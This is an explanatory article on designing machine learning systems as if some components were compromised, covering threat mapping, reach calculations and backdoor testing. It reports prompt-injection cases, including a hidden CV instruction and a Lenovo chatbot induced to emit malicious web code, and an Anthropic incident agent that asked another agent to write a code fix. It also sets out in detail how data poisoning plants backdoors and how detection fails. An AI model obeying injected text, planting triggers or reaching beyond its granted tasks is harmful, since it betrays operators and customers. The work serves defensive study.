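# Designing machine learning systems on the assumption that some of their components are compromised

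## What it means to assume that a component is compromised

Assumed breach is an approach to security engineering in which designers plan a system as if an attacker already controlled some unknown part of it. In machine learning, that part could be the data a model learns from, the model, the software and machines around it, or the people and suppliers with access to any of these. Engineers who follow this approach still patch software and guard passwords to keep attackers out, but they also ask how much harm would follow if those defenses failed at one point, and they try to design the system so that the harm would be tolerable.

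Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in data, so programmers do not have to write out every rule. The resulting program, the model, stores those patterns as numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

### The parts of a typical system

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer first gathers data, including old emails and perhaps text from public websites or a dataset that somebody else published. Staff or contractors clean the data and label examples. The finished dataset goes into storage, and the training code reads it from there. That code relies on libraries that outsiders wrote, and it runs on hardware that the retailer may rent. Training produces the model's weights. Many firms skip most of these steps and download weights that another organisation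 has trained, or pay to query that organisation's model over the internet.

A build server then packages the model with the retailer's own code and publishes the package to the machines that answer customers. The assistant receives each email together with instructions that the developers wrote. It acts through connected tools, here the order database and the payment system, and each tool requires a credential, such as a password or key. If the retailer buys from several model providers, an AI gateway (software that routes requests to them) holds the keys for all of them. Logs and customer feedback often go into the next round of training, so data that the assistant receives while in use can become training data.

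Each of these parts is a component, which here means anything the system depends on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives a shorter list for AI supply chains (training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services) and warns that each may contain weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Credentials and people also belong on the list.

### Compromise, reach and the terms that go with them

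A component is compromised when an attacker can read, alter or direct it. In December 2022 someone disguised malicious files as part of PyTorch, a framework for building models, and uploaded them to the Python Package Index, a public store of code. Developers who installed those files had a compromised library, although nobody had altered their own code. The UK National Cyber Security Centre cites the case in its advice on software dependencies.

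A component's reach, which engineers also call its blast radius, is everything an attacker can read, change or cause once that component is compromised. The NCSC describes a fault in MLflow, a tool for managing models through their life cycle. Researchers found the fault in March 2023, and it let a remote attacker read any file on the machine running the MLflow server. The damage depended on what else the machine held. If it stored cloud credentials as well as experiment records, the attacker could also use them to access other systems or data.

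Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The retailer's assistant might hold a key that can refund the order under discussion, up to a fixed sum, and that expires when the conversation ends. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and so must be checked. A stranger's email crosses such a boundary when it enters the assistant's input. In the same example, assuming breach means supposing that an attacker already controls the labelling contractor's account, and working out what that attacker could do to the refunds.

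### Where the idea comes from

The principles are much older than the machine learning systems to which they now apply. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into three kinds: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Engineers now call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. If customers' emails leak out of the training data, the retailer has lost confidentiality. If someone alters the weights so that the assistant approves false claims, the assistant has lost integrity. If a flood of requests takes it offline during a sale, it has lost availability. An attacker can damage one of these without affecting the others. Saltzer and Schroeder note, for example, that a person may be able to change information without being able to see it. They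 also warn that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for wanting general principles still holds. Security is a negative requirement because the aim is to prevent every unauthorised use, and proving success would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. Attempts to break into many different general-purpose computers of the time had all succeeded. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", they offered eight design principles that tend to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws. Five of them matter most here.

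Least privilege is meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. Least common mechanism means that users share as little machinery as possible, because every shared part is a possible path from one user to another. An AI gateway that holds everybody's keys is one such shared part.

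Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard in security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not thrived. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their eight design principles were most useful as warnings rather than absolute rules, and that any design violating one deserves a careful second look.

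#### Parts that stop and parts that give false answers

A second line of thought comes from research on fault tolerance, the study of how to keep a system working when some of its parts break. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A fail-stop component halts in a way that other components can detect. A component with a Byzantine failure keeps running and can do anything, including sending false results and colluding with other faulty components.

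This difference affects how many copies of a program a designer needs. Suppose the copies run on separate processors and the designer wants the right output even if *t* of them fail. If failed copies stop, *t* + 1 copies are enough, because at least one keeps running and every output that arrives is correct. If failed copies can send false outputs, the designer needs 2*t* + 1 copies and has to take the majority answer, so that *t* + 1 correct outputs outvote *t* false ones. Tolerating one failure therefore takes two copies in the first case and three in the second.

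Tolerating compromised components is harder when the components have to reach agreement by sending each other messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals around a besieged city, some of them traitors, who must agree on a common plan. With three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and then hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", he cannot tell which of the two is the traitor. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If the generals can sign their messages unforgeably, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors, which is one reason defences against compromise so often use cryptographic signatures.

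A component under an attacker's control belongs in the Byzantine class. It may work normally for months, so an alarm that detects only outages will miss it. Voting among copies also helps less than one would calculate by assuming that the copies fail independently. Schneider relies on the physical and electrical isolation of processors to make their failures independent. That isolation protects against a burnt-out circuit, but three copies of a model with the same tampered weights will still agree on the same wrong answer.

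Schneider's way of stating a guarantee does apply to compromised components. A system is *t* fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than *t* components fail during the period of interest. Similarly, a designer who assumes breach should be able to state which components an attacker can control, and how many at once, while the promised protection still works. The designer can't assume that every component is compromised at once, because there would be nothing left to build the protection with.

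#### Zero trust

Company networks traditionally relied on a guarded perimeter. Anyone who had logged in, including an attacker, could reach many resources. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, traces the reaction against this design through work at the US Department of Defense and the Jericho Forum's 2004 campaign to the analyst John Kindervag, who coined the name "zero trust". It defines zero trust in terms of accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Zero trust has made complete mediation, which Smith had found in decline, a central principle again.

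In the NIST model, software called a policy decision point evaluates each request for a resource based on who is asking, the security of the device, and circumstances such as time and location. A policy enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. Permission to use one resource does not grant permission to use another. There is always a trusted zone behind the checkpoint, which Rose and colleagues compare to the gate area of an airport, where everyone who has passed security screening is trusted. They advise designers to keep this zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to the resource.

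The approach has limits that matter for machine learning. Rose and colleagues write that its tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous members of the public, whose devices and habits no organisation can govern. The retailer's assistant takes in text from such people. It also holds valid credentials and runs on an approved machine, so if a customer's email led it to request an improper refund, the request would pass checks of identity and device.

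### Why learned components make the assumption more pressing

The PyTorch and MLflow cases were both ordinary software problems, but learned components add difficulties of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* lists several that the NCSC named in 2022, including reliance on data, the opacity of a model's logic and the difficulty of verifying its behaviour.

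According to joint guidelines published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), "training data defines system behaviour". Someone who can edit the training set can therefore change what the system does without changing its code. They can make it worse in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. So permission to edit a dataset deserves as much caution as permission to edit the program.

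Reviewers also cannot read a model's billions of weights as they would read source code. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on line-by-line inspection to find flaws that normal use does not reveal, and they called for small, simple designs to make that inspection possible. Testing only partly makes up for the lack of inspection, because a model may receive billions of different inputs and some systems keep learning while in use. According to the NCSC, such systems can produce several new versions a day, each needing fresh security checks.

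Language models have a further weakness, which is that they receive their developers' instructions and a stranger's text in one stream. This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text. A job applicant, for example, could hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. In a conventional database, programmers can use parameterised queries to ensure that the database never treats a user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post, NCSC technical director David C argues that no equivalent separation exists inside a language model, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. For a model with tools, David C advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The model's reach, as the term is used above, includes the reach of every tool it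 can call.

### What the NCSC asked of designers

In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), under the heading "Design for security", the NCSC asked designers to consider how the wider system could limit the impact if an attacker damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the machine learning component. It told them to work through what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would find out, given that the model cannot be relied on to detect the change. They were also to consider what the larger system would do if the model no longer worked as intended.

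The NCSC's suggested remedies were mainly controls outside the model, such as explicit if-then rules. In the retailer's case, a few lines of code could reject any refund larger than the order it belongs to, whatever the model proposed. The agency also suggested diversity, for instance using several models with different architectures or training them on different subsets of the data. This provides some of the independence that voting requires. The agency acknowledged that restricting a model's effect may also make it less useful.

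The joint guidelines of November 2023 moved the request under the heading of threat modelling, which means systematically listing who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre text has developers assess the effects on the system, its users, organisations and wider society "if an AI component is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". The NCSC used the same heading when it revised its own principles, on 22 May 2024 according to DataGuidance's *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles*, and renamed them *Machine learning principles*. This version has designers draw up a high-level threat model, review it for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and refine it during development. It keeps the advice on outside rules as one example of "layers of countermeasures", but the passage no longer contains the plain request to limit the impact, the suggestion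 of diverse models, or the warning about lost usefulness. Engineers now have a more definite procedure, but its purpose was clearer in the older version.

Both versions leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In 2022 the NCSC explained that its development workflow was unique and that further precautions "may be necessary"; by 2024 it said they were "likely required". The omission matters more now because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models. The practice environments and the software that assigns rewards are also components, and an attacker who could alter either might change what the model learns. The 2023 joint guidelines cover all types of machine learning, but in more general terms.

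In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim guidance on agents, AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. The agency intends to replace it with a formal version. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC urged isolation, human oversight and tight access controls. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the agency also tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, and asks them to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any technical control, because an agent that acts more freely can do more damage once compromised.

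## Mapping the components and what each could do in an attacker's hands

To plan for a compromised component, designers need to know what each one could do to the rest of the system. In threat modelling by component, they list the components, suppose that an attacker controls each in turn, and work out what the attacker could affect from there. The resulting map shows which component would do the most harm if compromised and which permissions to remove first.

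The example is a small version of the retailer's support assistant. It answers questions about orders, and staff handle all refunds. Its components, permissions and sums of money are illustrative.

### Drawing the system and listing its parts

The team starts by drawing how data moves. A customer's email arrives as a ticket. The assistant, a program the retailer wrote, reads the ticket through a ticket tool and looks up help pages in a document store. It then sends the ticket and the help pages through an AI gateway to a language model, and the answer comes back through the gateway. Closed tickets go into an archive. Each month staff check some of them, and a fine-tuning job trains the model on the tickets they checked.

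Some components never handle a customer's email but can still affect the assistant. The build server, for instance, can replace the assistant's code. So the team also draws a map of access, showing who holds each credential and who can change each component's code, data or settings.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, includes a useful list of what to map: components, data flows, trust boundaries, external services, the points where people make decisions, and the points of access during training and use. The NCSC suggests describing the model like any other component, with its inputs, outputs and limits, such as the range of values it can produce. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors as well.

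For each component on the list, the team asks what an attacker who controlled it could read, change and cause. At this stage, the entry is the same whether the attacker got in through a stolen password, a software flaw or a bribed administrator.

| Component | What its holder could do | Direct access to |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Plant instructions in a help page | Assistant |
| Ticket tool | Read open tickets, post replies, plant instructions in a ticket | Assistant |
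| Assistant | Read open tickets and send customers false answers | Ticket tool |
| Gateway | Read every prompt, rewrite the model's answers, use the stored keys | Assistant; with the shared key, also document store, ticket archive, fine-tuning job and log store |
| Model | Choose what the assistant says and does | Assistant |
| Fine-tuning job | Replace the model's weights, read past tickets | Model, ticket archive |
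| Ticket archive | Read years of customer records, alter training examples | Model, through the next training run |
| Log store | Read copies of past conversations | Nothing further |
| Build server | Replace the code of three other components | Assistant, gateway, fine-tuning job |

The gateway has so much access because someone set it up with a cloud key that the company already used elsewhere. The key never expires, and it grants access to four components that the gateway doesn't need to use.

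The table also depends on an assumption that the team should write down. It lists the ticket tool as having no access to the model because staff check each ticket before the model learns from it. If staff only skim the tickets, any customer can write training data, and the map needs another arrow to show this.

### Following the access onward

An attacker can use access to one component to reach others. MITRE records a 2020 case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which a wrong setting let anyone register an account on its private code repository. An outside researcher who gained access found credentials for the live system there, along with keys to separate cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples.

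Paths can also run through people. In 2025 researchers at Cybernews sent Lenovo's support chatbot a product question with instructions to include malicious web code in its answer. The chatbot complied, its answer was saved in the chat history, and the researchers asked for a human. When the support agent opened the transcript, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the researchers the cookie that kept the agent logged in. According to MITRE, an attacker with a valid cookie could have entered the support platform as that agent. A map that stopped at the chatbot's reply would have missed this path to the agent's account. The retailer's map has no arrow to staff accounts because its ticket tool displays replies as plain text, which is also worth recording.

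Teams sometimes leave a path off the map because they don't expect any component to use it. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. An agent that helped with security incidents could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the team moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then used Slack to ask a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that designers should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the model can't do. A map based on permissions would have shown this path before the upgrade, since both agents could already use Slack.

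#### The formal version

The map is a directed graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from *i* to *j* if control of *i* gives access to *j*. The reach of *i*, written *R*(*i*), is the set containing *i* and every component reachable from it by following arrows.

A path continues only through components that the attacker can alter or direct. It ends at a component the attacker can only read, unless the attacker finds something there, such as a password, that opens another component. Splitting a component also helps when different users have very different access to it, so the example separates the ticket tool, which handles open tickets, from the archive of old ones.

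Nine components are few enough to trace by hand. For a larger system, a short program can start at each component in turn and mark everything that component can reach.

An attacker who controls the gateway can reach eight of the nine components, all except the build server. The gateway has direct access to the assistant, document store, archive, fine-tuning job and log store. The attacker can reach the ticket tool through the assistant and the model through the fine-tuning job.

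### Ranking the components and choosing what to cut

Counting components gives only a rough ranking, because some are worth much more than others. Suppose the retailer estimates the loss from a compromise of each component alone, including legal costs and repairs. Adding up these figures for every component within a given component's reach gives the total loss from that reach. The next table shows these totals before and after the retailer replaces the gateway's shared key with keys that expire within an hour and can each only send queries to one model.

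| Component | Loss from this component alone (£ thousand) | Components in reach, before → after | Loss from reach, before → after (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build server | 50 | 9 → 7 | 1,700 → 1,290 |
| Gateway | 50 | 8 → 3 | 1,650 → 190 |
| Fine-tuning job | 20 | 5 → 5 | 1,190 → 1,190 |
| Ticket archive | 1,000 | 4 → 4 | 1,170 → 1,170 |
| Log store | 400 | 1 → 1 | 400 → 400 |
| Model | 30 | 3 → 3 | 170 → 170 |
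| Document store | 10 | 3 → 3 | 150 → 150 |
| Assistant | 40 | 2 → 2 | 140 → 140 |
| Ticket tool | 100 | 2 → 2 | 140 → 140 |

The log store has the smallest reach by count but comes fifth by loss, because it holds copies of customers' conversations.

The team chooses to cut arrows that no task requires and whose removal greatly shrinks an attacker's reach. The shared key accounts for four such arrows. Teams usually cut them by narrowing credentials, separating networks and tightening file permissions.

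The new keys do not isolate the gateway completely. It still carries the model's answers, so whoever controls it can rewrite them and steer the assistant, which can open tickets. The retailer can't remove the arrow from the gateway to the assistant while the gateway carries those answers, but it can limit what the assistant may do. The new keys also reduce the reach of the build server, although the build server itself hasn't changed. It can replace the gateway's code and so use the gateway's keys, and because those keys now open less, its reach drops from nine components to seven.

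The map doesn't include time, so it shows the benefit of keys that open few components but not of keys that expire quickly. A stolen key that expires within an hour gives the attacker less time to use it than a longer-lived key to the same components.

#### Expected yearly loss

Some teams go further and put a yearly figure on the whole system. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an attack starts at component *i* during a year, and let *L*(*R*(*i*)) be the loss from that component's reach. The expected yearly loss is then

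*E* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *L*(*R*(*i*)),

where the sum runs over all components. The probability must refer to where an attack starts. If it also included attacks that arrive from another component, the formula would count the same damage twice. Adding up losses is a simplification too, since one leak from both the archive and the logs might cost less than two separate leaks.

With a placeholder probability of 2% for every component, the gateway contributes 0.02 × £1,650,000 = £33,000 a year before the change and 0.02 × £190,000 = £3,800 after it. The total for all nine components falls by £37,400, from £134,200 to £96,800. The gateway accounts for £29,200 of that reduction and the build server for £8,200.

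### Using published catalogues to complete the list

A team that works only from memory will overlook things, and public catalogues of attacks are a good check. MITRE's ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as possible targets for lateral movement, which means getting from one component to another. It adds that AI agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The retailer's team can go down such a list and check that every item it has is on the map.

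More detailed entries cover parts that are easy to forget. MITRE's *AI Software* includes inference engines (the programs that run a trained model), configuration files and example notebooks shipped with software packages. MITRE's *Data* includes outside labelling services, whose labels an attacker could alter. The retailer's map omits the inference engine, although the system needs one to load the weights and compute the answers.

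NIST's taxonomy, now in the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), is more useful for working out what each holder could do. For generative models, it distinguishes four attacker capabilities and names the attacks that each allows. In the retailer's system, the ticket archive gives control of training data, which allows poisoning. Any customer has query access, the ability to send the model requests. The document store gives control of resources that the model reads while in use, which allows prompt injection through a help page. The fine-tuning job gives control of the model itself.

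An attacker may also combine capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks typically require control of both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* also warns that some attacks through a supplier need a second point of access. That access is easy to get at the retailer, where someone who has altered the archive can email the assistant as a customer. The team should therefore assume that every attacker can do at least what a customer can.

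Both catalogues leave gaps. NIST's four capabilities do not include rewriting the model's answers on their way back, which the retailer's gateway could do. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. A team can look up those attacks in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on October 13, 2026, added techniques that involve AI, so the two MITRE catalogues now overlap somewhat.

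The NIST taxonomy also excludes honest mistakes. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre matched its own list of risks to NIST's entries, it found five entries for data poisoning and none for low-quality data, because low-quality data is not an intentional attack. The taxonomy also deliberately does not cover how organisations should decide what to do about the attacks it describes. No public catalogue can list the retailer's own permissions, which determine what a compromised component can reach.

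### Where maps go wrong

A threat model based on the retailer's list of components is easier to keep current than one that goes through the catalogues attack by attack, because the list changes only when the retailer changes its system. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks of this kind between 2021 and July 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one phase of work on ATLAS added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. A new way of breaking into the gateway may make an attack there more likely, but it doesn't change what an attacker could reach from the gateway.

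Teams also tend to map the product and leave out the tools around it, especially build servers, logs and security scanners. The retailer's map omits a security scanner that checks the code on the build server and runs with the build server's permissions. Anyone who controls the scanner therefore controls the build server and the six other components that the build server can still reach. Attackers did compromise a security scanner in March 2026. At the placeholder probability of 2%, adding the scanner raises the expected yearly loss by about £26,000, nearly seven times what the gateway contributes after the change of keys.

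Another error is false precision. If a team writes 1.7% for one component and 2.3% for another, the resulting ranking looks like a measurement, but few organisations have the records to support such figures. A range reflects the uncertainty better and is often enough to make a decision. If the chance of an attack starting at the gateway is between 0.5% and 10% a year, the new keys save an expected £7,300 to £146,000 a year on the gateway alone. If they cost £5,000 a year to run, the retailer should buy them even at the low end of that range.

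ATLAS helps somewhat in judging likelihood by marking how far each technique has progressed, from research to demonstrations to real attacks. For example, MITRE classes publishing poisoned models as "realized", but publishing poisoned datasets only as "demonstrated". These labels can help a team order its work, but they don't give the chance that anyone will try a technique on this retailer.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

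Sceptics object that all such figures are guesses, and that multiplying guesses gives a worse one. They are right about the totals, and the £96,800 a year given for the retailer is not a reliable prediction of its losses.

The decision about the keys doesn't depend on those totals, because the change leaves each component's reach either the same or a subset of what it was. As long as losing fewer components never costs more, the expected loss can't rise, whatever the probabilities of attack are, unless the change raises one of them. The gateway's loss from reach fell from £1,650,000 to £190,000, so an attack starting there would have to become more than eight times as likely to cancel the benefit.

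Clinton also estimates an agent's blast radius without probabilities, by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (from an anomaly to a true incident). Clinton assesses likelihood separately, by asking what untrusted content the agent takes in. If it takes in none, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero. That estimate is too low for a designer who assumes breach. The incident agent read only internal logs and Slack messages, but Clinton acknowledges that someone with a compromised account could have planted instructions there.

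A comparison of reach has to include anything that the change adds. Narrow keys, for example, usually need a service to issue them, and if that service can issue a key to everything, its reach may be larger than the gateway's was. Reach alone also can't settle a choice between two projects when each protects something the other leaves exposed. If the retailer can afford to either lock down the build server or move old tickets offline, but not both, it has to judge how likely each attack is and how much each loss would hurt.

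## Testing a model or dataset for tampering, and what a clean result does not show

The retailer's map used 2% as a placeholder for the chance that an attack starts in the model. Testing the model, and the tickets it learns from, for tampering is an obvious way to improve that estimate. Some tests catch most of the backdoors that researchers have tried them on, but none can rule out tampering, and for some backdoors there is a proof that no practical test could rule them out.

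### How poisoning puts a backdoor into a model

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the examples, regardless of who wrote them. In a poisoned dataset, some examples pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants, while the rest show normal behaviour. A model that fits both kinds produces the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. At the retailer, the examples would be old tickets, and the planted behaviour might be to tell a customer that staff have approved a refund.

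Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because typical inputs don't contain its trigger. If none of 1,000 test questions includes the trigger phrase, the score can be the same before and after poisoning. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. On four standard benchmarks, the models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models trained the same way. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%, but a tester can see such a shift only by comparing the model with a clean version, which somebody who downloads a model rarely has.

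### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They then gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already indicated noticeably worse text.

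One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

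Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for the main experiment because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models. The result shows that a small, fixed number of documents can tie a behaviour to a trigger, but not that 250 documents could teach a model to write insecure code. Anthropic notes that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant. The study also does not establish whether a backdoor from early training survives later safety training, or whether the pattern holds above 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker must also get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them.

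Even so, the finding rules out some shortcuts. Suppose the retailer accepts any dataset in which less than 0.1% of the examples look suspicious. It would then accept a dataset of more than 250,000 examples that included 250 poisoned ones, even if a filter had spotted all of them.

### Clean data can make the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data to a poisoned dataset strengthens the poison's effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, a copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael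 and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression model. If every example contains both the number task and the name, either could account for the German, and training tends to link it to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the name or the German, so adding them shifts the link to the name. In an experiment with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

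The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When given unrelated questions with that instruction, the model gave misaligned (broadly harmful) answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate with that instruction to 15.7%, but did not change the rate with a normal instruction.

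This result is more consistent with that of Souly and colleagues than it first seems. Their fine-tuning data always included poisoned examples and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The data therefore already contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, which may be why adding more clean data changed so little.

The finding means that a batch of the retailer's tickets can pass a trial run on its own and still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the archive. A trial should therefore use the full mixture that the model will learn from. Even then, it will reveal the backdoor only if the tester tries the name that triggers it.

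### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tests may close some of these gaps, but testing has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but secretly keeps a key, which lets it choose the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

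In formal terms, honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1 to each input *x*. The dishonest firm produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. The key lets it turn any *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = alarm] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = alarm]|

is negligible. In other words, the test raises an alarm on backdoored models almost exactly as often as on clean ones. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

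The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send the model inputs, the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. Someone with the key hides a valid signature in the fine details of an input, and the check flips the model's answer. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so no tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Someone who studied the weights might notice the added check.

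Goldwasser and colleagues also describe ways of tampering that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. These work on two simpler kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features (a way of transforming inputs with random numbers) and networks with a single hidden layer. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering in the first kind of model would require solving hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the second, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which means finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm solves these problems, but nobody has proved it.

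The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. The versions that withstand inspection of the weights don't cover large language models. They also require control of the training run, which an attacker who can only slip documents into a dataset doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors made by poisoning would probably be detectable.

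Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

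Kaneko's result is less useful to the retailer than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attack exercises or an incident. The proof is about working out the attacker's rule from those examples. Kaneko treats noticing that a backdoor exists as a separate problem.

### What the available checks find

#### Filtering the data

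Filters remove suspect examples before training, and they work best when something in the example looks wrong. In the German experiment, a filter searching for German text would have found none. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Anyone who downloads a finished model usually can't filter its training data, because the publisher hasn't released the data.

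#### Testing behaviour

Testers can also try to provoke a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers six models whose weights anyone can download. Feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt exposed a trigger in 2.16% of tries, with false alarms in 0.17% of tries on clean models. Repeating the same prompt exposed a trigger in 0.83% of tries, with no false alarms.

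A low success rate per try matters less if the tester can try many times. If tries were independent and every model had the average rate, 106 rounds of feeding back outputs would expose a trigger 90% of the time. They would also raise at least one false alarm on about 16% of clean models. But success rates varied widely between models. The feedback method succeeded in 7% of tries on Qwen-3, while neither method found anything on one of the six models, so a tester can't assume that more tries will eventually work.

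Hughes and colleagues gave the tester more help. The tester had the weights, knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, and tried the planted trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words). The trigger had the strongest effect of any candidate in 14 of 28 settings. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically, without a list of candidates, never found it. A strong effect also did not prove that a model had a backdoor. One model classified messages as safe or unsafe, and 97% of the random tokens made it call a harmful message safe.

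A tester who doesn't know what behaviour to look for faces a harder problem. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" also has a trigger, in a sense. A search for any conditional behaviour would turn up many harmless triggers like this.

#### Scanning the model's files

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports the strongest results for scanning downloaded models. Its scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It collects 510 outputs by prompting the model with the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, which often makes the model repeat training text. It then tries pieces of recurring strings as triggers. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from normal,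 and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

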